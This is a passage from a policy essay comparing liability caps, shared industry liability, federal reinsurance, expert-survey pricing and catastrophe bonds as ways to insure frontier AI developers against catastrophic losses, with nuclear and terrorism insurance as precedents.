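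The second layer of the American system gives operators little reason to be careful. The owner of a single reactor contributes $158 million, about 1% of the money the owners raise, whether the accident is its own or another company's. Nuclear companies have other reasons to be careful, including government inspectors and the risk of losing a plant worth billions of dollars.

Under federal law, the government pays all damages owed by the contractors that run the Department of Energy's own nuclear facilities, up to $16.6 billion an accident. In return, it can fine them for breaking safety rules, and employees and directors who break the rules knowingly and wilfully can face criminal penalties. These punishments can apply even if nobody has been hurt.

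### Should AI developers have a cap?

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) proposes a similar bargain for frontier AI. Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. They would have to carry insurance, and the law would cap their liability.

He would channel liability to developers because they can usually prevent an accident more cheaply than their customers can, especially as models need less supervision. This reason is weaker when a customer, such as a hospital, gives an AI agent passwords the agent doesn't need. But the rule would cover only catastrophes and near misses, so people could still sue the hospital over ordinary mistakes.

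A statute would also have to define these events. Trout suggests using the amount of damage, the type of failure or weapon, or the people and infrastructure affected. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns that the parties may dispute what counts as an AI incident. A nuclear regulator can measure a release of radiation, but after an epidemic it might be unclear whether any AI model was involved.

Trout argues that insurance would be unaffordable without a cap on liability, and that a company's wealth already limits what it can lose. If lawmakers set the cap well above that wealth and require insurance, developers would face more liability than they do now. He thinks a cap much higher than $200 billion would hardly make developers more careful and would mostly lead them to reduce their activity.

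This argument is sound for a developer worth $50 billion, but not for one such as Google's parent, Alphabet, which is worth far more than $200 billion. Suppose a model would earn such a company $5 billion but carried a 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. If the company could pay for all the harm, it would expect to owe $10 billion and would not release the model. With a $200 billion cap, it would expect to owe $2 billion and would release it. In this case, the higher liability would rightly make the developer do less.

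Weil objects to using Price-Anderson as a model. He argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe but not highly capable AI systems, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes, either themselves or through private insurers. In his view, the Price-Anderson arrangement makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes.

His objection is strongest for the richest developers, because a poorer one couldn't pay $1 trillion with or without a cap. The $2 billion of punitive damages in his drug-trial example would be well below a $200 billion cap, as long as the cap applied to each event separately. Trout's definition includes such near misses. But Trout doubts that these awards would send developers a clear signal, and suspects that some developers would rather invest in good lawyers than in safety.

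### Making rivals pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when a developer can't pay the full cost of a catastrophe, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. He borrows the idea from American state funds that use contributions from solvent insurers to pay the customers of a bankrupt insurer.

If one of five developers has $50 billion and causes $250 billion of harm, it loses everything and the other four owe the remaining $200 billion between them. Their shares depend on a formula for how risky each one is, which might use computing power, model size and AI revenue. A developer with a 40% share would owe $80 billion.

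If the chance of this catastrophe is 1% a year, the rival's expected loss is $800 million a year. It would be willing to spend $100 million on inspections that halved the chance, since that would cut its expected loss by $400 million. The developers would therefore have a reason to watch each other. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices and outside audits, share safety tools and perhaps insure each other through a mutual. He suggests an antitrust exemption to remove any doubt that the law allows them to cooperate.

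But suppose the inspections cost $500 million. The four rivals would together save $1 billion, yet none would pay for the inspections alone, because even the largest would save only $400 million. Trout points out that American reactor owners have shared liability this way since a 1975 law, but didn't create an effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island. The comparison is a little unfair to Friedman, because an owner then owed at most $5 million per reactor for somebody else's accident, and an $80 billion bill would give firms a stronger reason to police each other.

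Nuclear plant operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. After one company ignored warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the regulator, which led to the removal of two top executives. Rivals can evidently discipline each other, although these companies began doing so only after a meltdown.

Friedman's formula has the same weakness as a tax on computing power. It would encourage developers to stay small but not to be careful, so their care would depend on the inspections.

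A developer could become more careless if its rivals help pay for the losses it causes, as in a mutual. Friedman's simplest answer is that rivals pay nothing until the developer has spent all its assets, which leaves it no better off than under present law. However, he worries that bankruptcy could interrupt important safety research or pass a dangerous model to a worse owner. To avoid this, rivals might have to pay earlier, perhaps through a loan that the developer must repay.

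The scheme can't raise more than the industry has. A pandemic that cost $16 trillion would probably bankrupt all five developers, and a Chinese developer might pay nothing under an American law. Friedman also acknowledges that his plan depends on courts finding someone liable.

### Federal reinsurance

Governments often help after a disaster even when no law requires it. A developer that expects such help already has a partial guarantee and pays nothing for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that a government that commits in advance to helping can at least ask for something in return, such as better security, more openness or a fee.

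*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) proposes three layers of cover. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover losses that recur but aren't catastrophic, and the federal government would reinsure the worst losses. Reinsurance pays the insurer rather than the developer, so private insurers would still deal with developers and make safety practices a condition of cover. The government would influence both insurers and developers through its eligibility rules, which it could change as it learned more.

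This pool is almost the opposite of Friedman's, because it pays for frequent accidents and leaves rare ones to taxpayers. It would gather useful data on ordinary failures, but developers would have less reason to worry about a rival that was careless only about catastrophes.

*Reinsuring AI* cites the federal terrorism insurance programme as one precedent. After a large enough attack, the government pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible. The deductible is a fifth of the insurer's yearly premiums for the relevant policies. An insurer that collected $1 billion in premiums and lost $1.2 billion would bear the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, or $400 million in all. The government would pay the other $800 million and could recover some of it through a surcharge on policyholders.

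The programme doesn't charge insurers in advance, so the government doesn't need to estimate the risk. That makes it easy to run, but the insurer gets the federal share on the same terms whether its customer is careful or careless. A similar programme for AI would rely on private insurers and the eligibility rules to keep developers careful.

### Can a government set the price by asking experts?

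Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government insure developers directly and charge them a risk-based fee for each large training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and a yearly survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities.

The United States has sold this kind of guarantee before, to owners of nuclear reactors. For reactors under 100 megawatts, the government still promises to pay for damage above the owner's insurance, up to a total of $560 million. Trout notes that the fee was a plant's maximum power multiplied by a fixed rate. This gave owners a small reason to build a less powerful reactor but no reason to run it more safely.

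To discourage experts from giving lazy or dishonest answers, Trout would pay them by a method called the *Bayesian Truth Serum*. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer it. The method then rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The main part of the score for an answer is

ln(actual share of experts who gave it / share they predicted).

Suppose experts are asked whether a certain kind of model has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster. They predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. A yes then scores ln(30/20), or about 0.41, and a no scores ln(70/80), or about −0.13. The method assumes that people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do. An expert who believes the answer is yes therefore expects a yes to score well, and does best by answering honestly if most of the others do too.

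Developers would still want to report low risks to keep their fees down. Trout suggests leaving a developer's own answers out of the calculation of its fee and making sure most respondents are independent. But a developer whose answers affected only its rivals' fees might exaggerate the risk instead. Trout would also fine developers for colluding and reward people who exposed it.

This plan would be cheap because nobody would need to inspect the developers. It also lets developers share what they think about a risk without revealing secrets. But it rewards honesty, and honest experts can all be wrong. The optimist and the pessimist in the licensing example would still want fees of $100 million and $50 billion, respectively. Combining their opinions in a survey wouldn't supply the evidence needed to settle which of them is right.

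The fee would also depend on the survey's questions. Trout's sample question is how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. If the survey didn't also cover safeguards, the fee would be another tax on computing power. He describes the programme as a kind of tax, and accepts that a government couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either. Even then, the fee could still discourage a dangerous training run.

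Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research, using a matching formula that favours projects with several supporters. The formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. If one developer gives a project $16 million, the project gets $16 million. If four developers give $4 million each, it gets (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)², or $64 million, of which $48 million comes from the fund. This would give developers a reason to support research that all of them could use. Trout acknowledges that both the survey method and the matching formula need more testing.

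### Catastrophe bonds for AI

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Weil and Reti, who runs a risk-quantification company, propose raising the money from investors instead of taxpayers. A developer sets up a separate company that sells catastrophe bonds and keeps the proceeds in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly *coupon*, much like an insurance premium. If a defined disaster occurs, some or all of the investors' money goes towards the developer's losses. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends.

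Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year, and would want an additional four to six times that for taking a risk they understand poorly. The coupon is then

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support between about $357 million ($50 million / 0.14) and $500 million ($50 million / 0.10). Reti and Weil round this to $350–500 million.

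That would pay for a third to a half of a $1 billion loss, but at most 0.05% of a $1 trillion one. If each developer sponsored its own bond, each would have only about $70–100 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years, which would still cover at most 0.5% of a $1 trillion loss. Bonds covering the full $1 trillion would cost $100–140 billion a year, and investors would have to put up many times the roughly $60 billion they held in all catastrophe bonds in 2025.

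Reti and Weil make clear that the 2% is a guess. If investors expected to lose 5% a year and wanted the same multiples of expected loss, the coupon would be 25% to 35%, and the $50 million would support only $143–200 million.

Reti and Weil would reward careful developers by tying each coupon to a Catastrophic Risk Index. Independent evaluators would examine a developer's safety practices, and investors would use the results as they use credit ratings, without having to inspect developers themselves. Reti's company could find customers in such a market, which is a reason to look closely at how good the index would be. The reward would also be small at first. On a $100 million bond, lowering the coupon from 14% to 10% would save a developer $4 million a year.

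The contract must also say what counts as a disaster. The bond could pay out when a court awards damages, which would be fairly accurate but might take years. Or it could pay out when industry-wide losses caused by AI pass a certain level. That avoids arguments about which developer was responsible, but it lets a careless developer share the cost of its failure with the others.

A third possible trigger is a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to more than a set amount of computing power. Investors would know quickly whether they had lost their money, but the event may not match the harm. The break-in at Hugging Face might have triggered such a bond although it did little damage, while a terrorist could use a model's advice without triggering it. The World Bank's pandemic bonds had this problem. They paid nothing for an Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,000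 people in Congo, because too few had died in other countries. Reti and Weil suggest that a measurable event could freeze the money until a court decides who is liable.

If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, Reti and Weil would take this as a sign that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. They could be right, but investors might also have refused to buy because the trigger was vague or because they disliked the timing of their losses.

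Investors buy ordinary catastrophe bonds partly because the disasters they cover, such as an earthquake in Japan, have little effect on most American shares. An AI catastrophe would probably make AI shares fall sharply, so many investors would lose money on their shares and their bonds at the same time. Reti and Weil reply that an investor could buy the bonds and bet against technology shares.

Such a bet could be expensive. Suppose an investor holds $10 million of the bonds and expects a catastrophe to cut the price of AI shares by 40%. Betting against $25 million of those shares would make up for losing the full $10 million. But if no catastrophe happened and the shares rose by 20%, the investor would lose $5 million on the bet and earn about $1.2 million from the bonds' coupon.
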